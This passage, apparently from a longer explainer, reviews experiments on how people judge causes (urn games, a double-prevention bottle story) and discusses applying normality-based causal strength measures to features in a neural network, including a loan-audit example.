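Quillien and Lucas designed a game to separate the two theories of judgement. A player draws one ball from each of four urns and wins with at least three coloured balls. Two of the urns have one coloured ball in ten, and the other two have nine in ten. Participants saw a player draw four coloured balls, so no single draw was necessary for the win. If we again set s to 0, the necessity–sufficiency formula gives the unlikely draws a strength of 0.08 and the likely ones 0.15, while the correlations are 0.62 for the unlikely draws and 0.13 for the likely ones. The 37 participants rated the unlikely draws higher, as the correlations predict, at 6.45 out of 9 on average against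 5.35 for the likely ones.

This was a small study, but a larger one with 191 participants supports the same conclusion. It used three urns, with 5, 50 and 95 per cent chances of yielding a coloured ball, and the player needed two coloured balls but drew three. Participants rated the 50 per cent draw highest (6.52, against 5.52 for the least likely draw and 5.12 for the most likely). Correlation predicts this, because the player usually fails on the 5 per cent urn and succeeds on the 95 per cent urn, so the 50 per cent urn decides the game. In a further study, the player failed to draw a coloured ball from the 95 per cent urn. Participants then rated the 5 per cent draw highest, which suggests that the actual outcome does affect the alternatives people imagine.

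Both theories predict abnormal deflation when there are two causes, so that result doesn't support one over the other. Degree of responsibility doesn't explain the urn results either, because every draw in the four-urn game has a degree of 1/2.

In *Norms moderate causal judgments in cases of double prevention*, O'Neill, Henne and colleagues compared the two theories on a story with inhibition. Mike knocks over a bottle, Jack reaches out to catch it, and Peter pushes Jack away. The story has the same structure as the earlier system Y = A AND (B OR NOT I), where Mike is A, Jack is I and Peter is B. Mike and Peter are both but-for causes with a degree of responsibility of 1. On a scale from 0 to 1, participants rated Mike at 0.69 and Peter at 0.60 when Jack could easily have caught the bottle, but at 0.80 and 0.53 when a catch was unlikely. Both theories explained about 36 per cent of the variation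 in ratings, but the correlation-based theory was somewhat better at predicting ratings it had not been fitted to.

No model of counterfactual reasoning has yet proved best. *Assessing alternative models of counterfactual reasoning* (2026) describes an experiment in which people judged both what would have happened otherwise and which cause was responsible. A new model, the Exogenous Sampler, performed as well as the leading ones.

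### What normality could mean for a feature

Icard and colleagues developed their measure to describe human judgements, so applying it to a network's features is a proposal rather than an established method. The simplest version would set P(A = 1) to the proportion of inputs in a reference set on which A is active.

Causal strength would then depend heavily on the choice of reference set. A feature for Roman landmarks might be active on 0.1 per cent of ordinary web text but on 40 per cent of questions about famous buildings. In the two-feature example, its strength would be 0.001 on the first set and 0.4 on the second, although the network is the same. Features in a sparse dictionary are designed to be active rarely, so duplicates would usually score close to 0 on general text, and a cut-off would discard them just as single ablations do.

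If A were active on 1 per cent of inputs and B on 30 per cent, B would have thirty times A's strength, even on a prompt where both were active and each was sufficient. This could help someone find the cause that explains the behaviour on the most prompts. But for an OR gate the formula only returns each feature's frequency, which the analyst has already measured.

The analyst would also have to vary the features independently. In ordinary runs of the two-feature example, A and B both copy X, so each correlates perfectly with the output, as would a copy of X that had no effect on the output. Quillien and Lucas use the simple correlation only in cases without such a common source, and their general measure intervenes on the candidate cause instead.

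Normality could also mean conforming to how the network ought to work. Suppose a bank's model rejects a loan applicant whose high debts and race are each sufficient for rejection. If the analyst treats the use of race as abnormal, the formula gives race less causal strength than debt. People also tend to see a rule-breaker as less of a cause when either cause is enough. An auditor would want to emphasise race instead, and could do so by testing whether race alone leads to a rejection when the applicant's debts are low.
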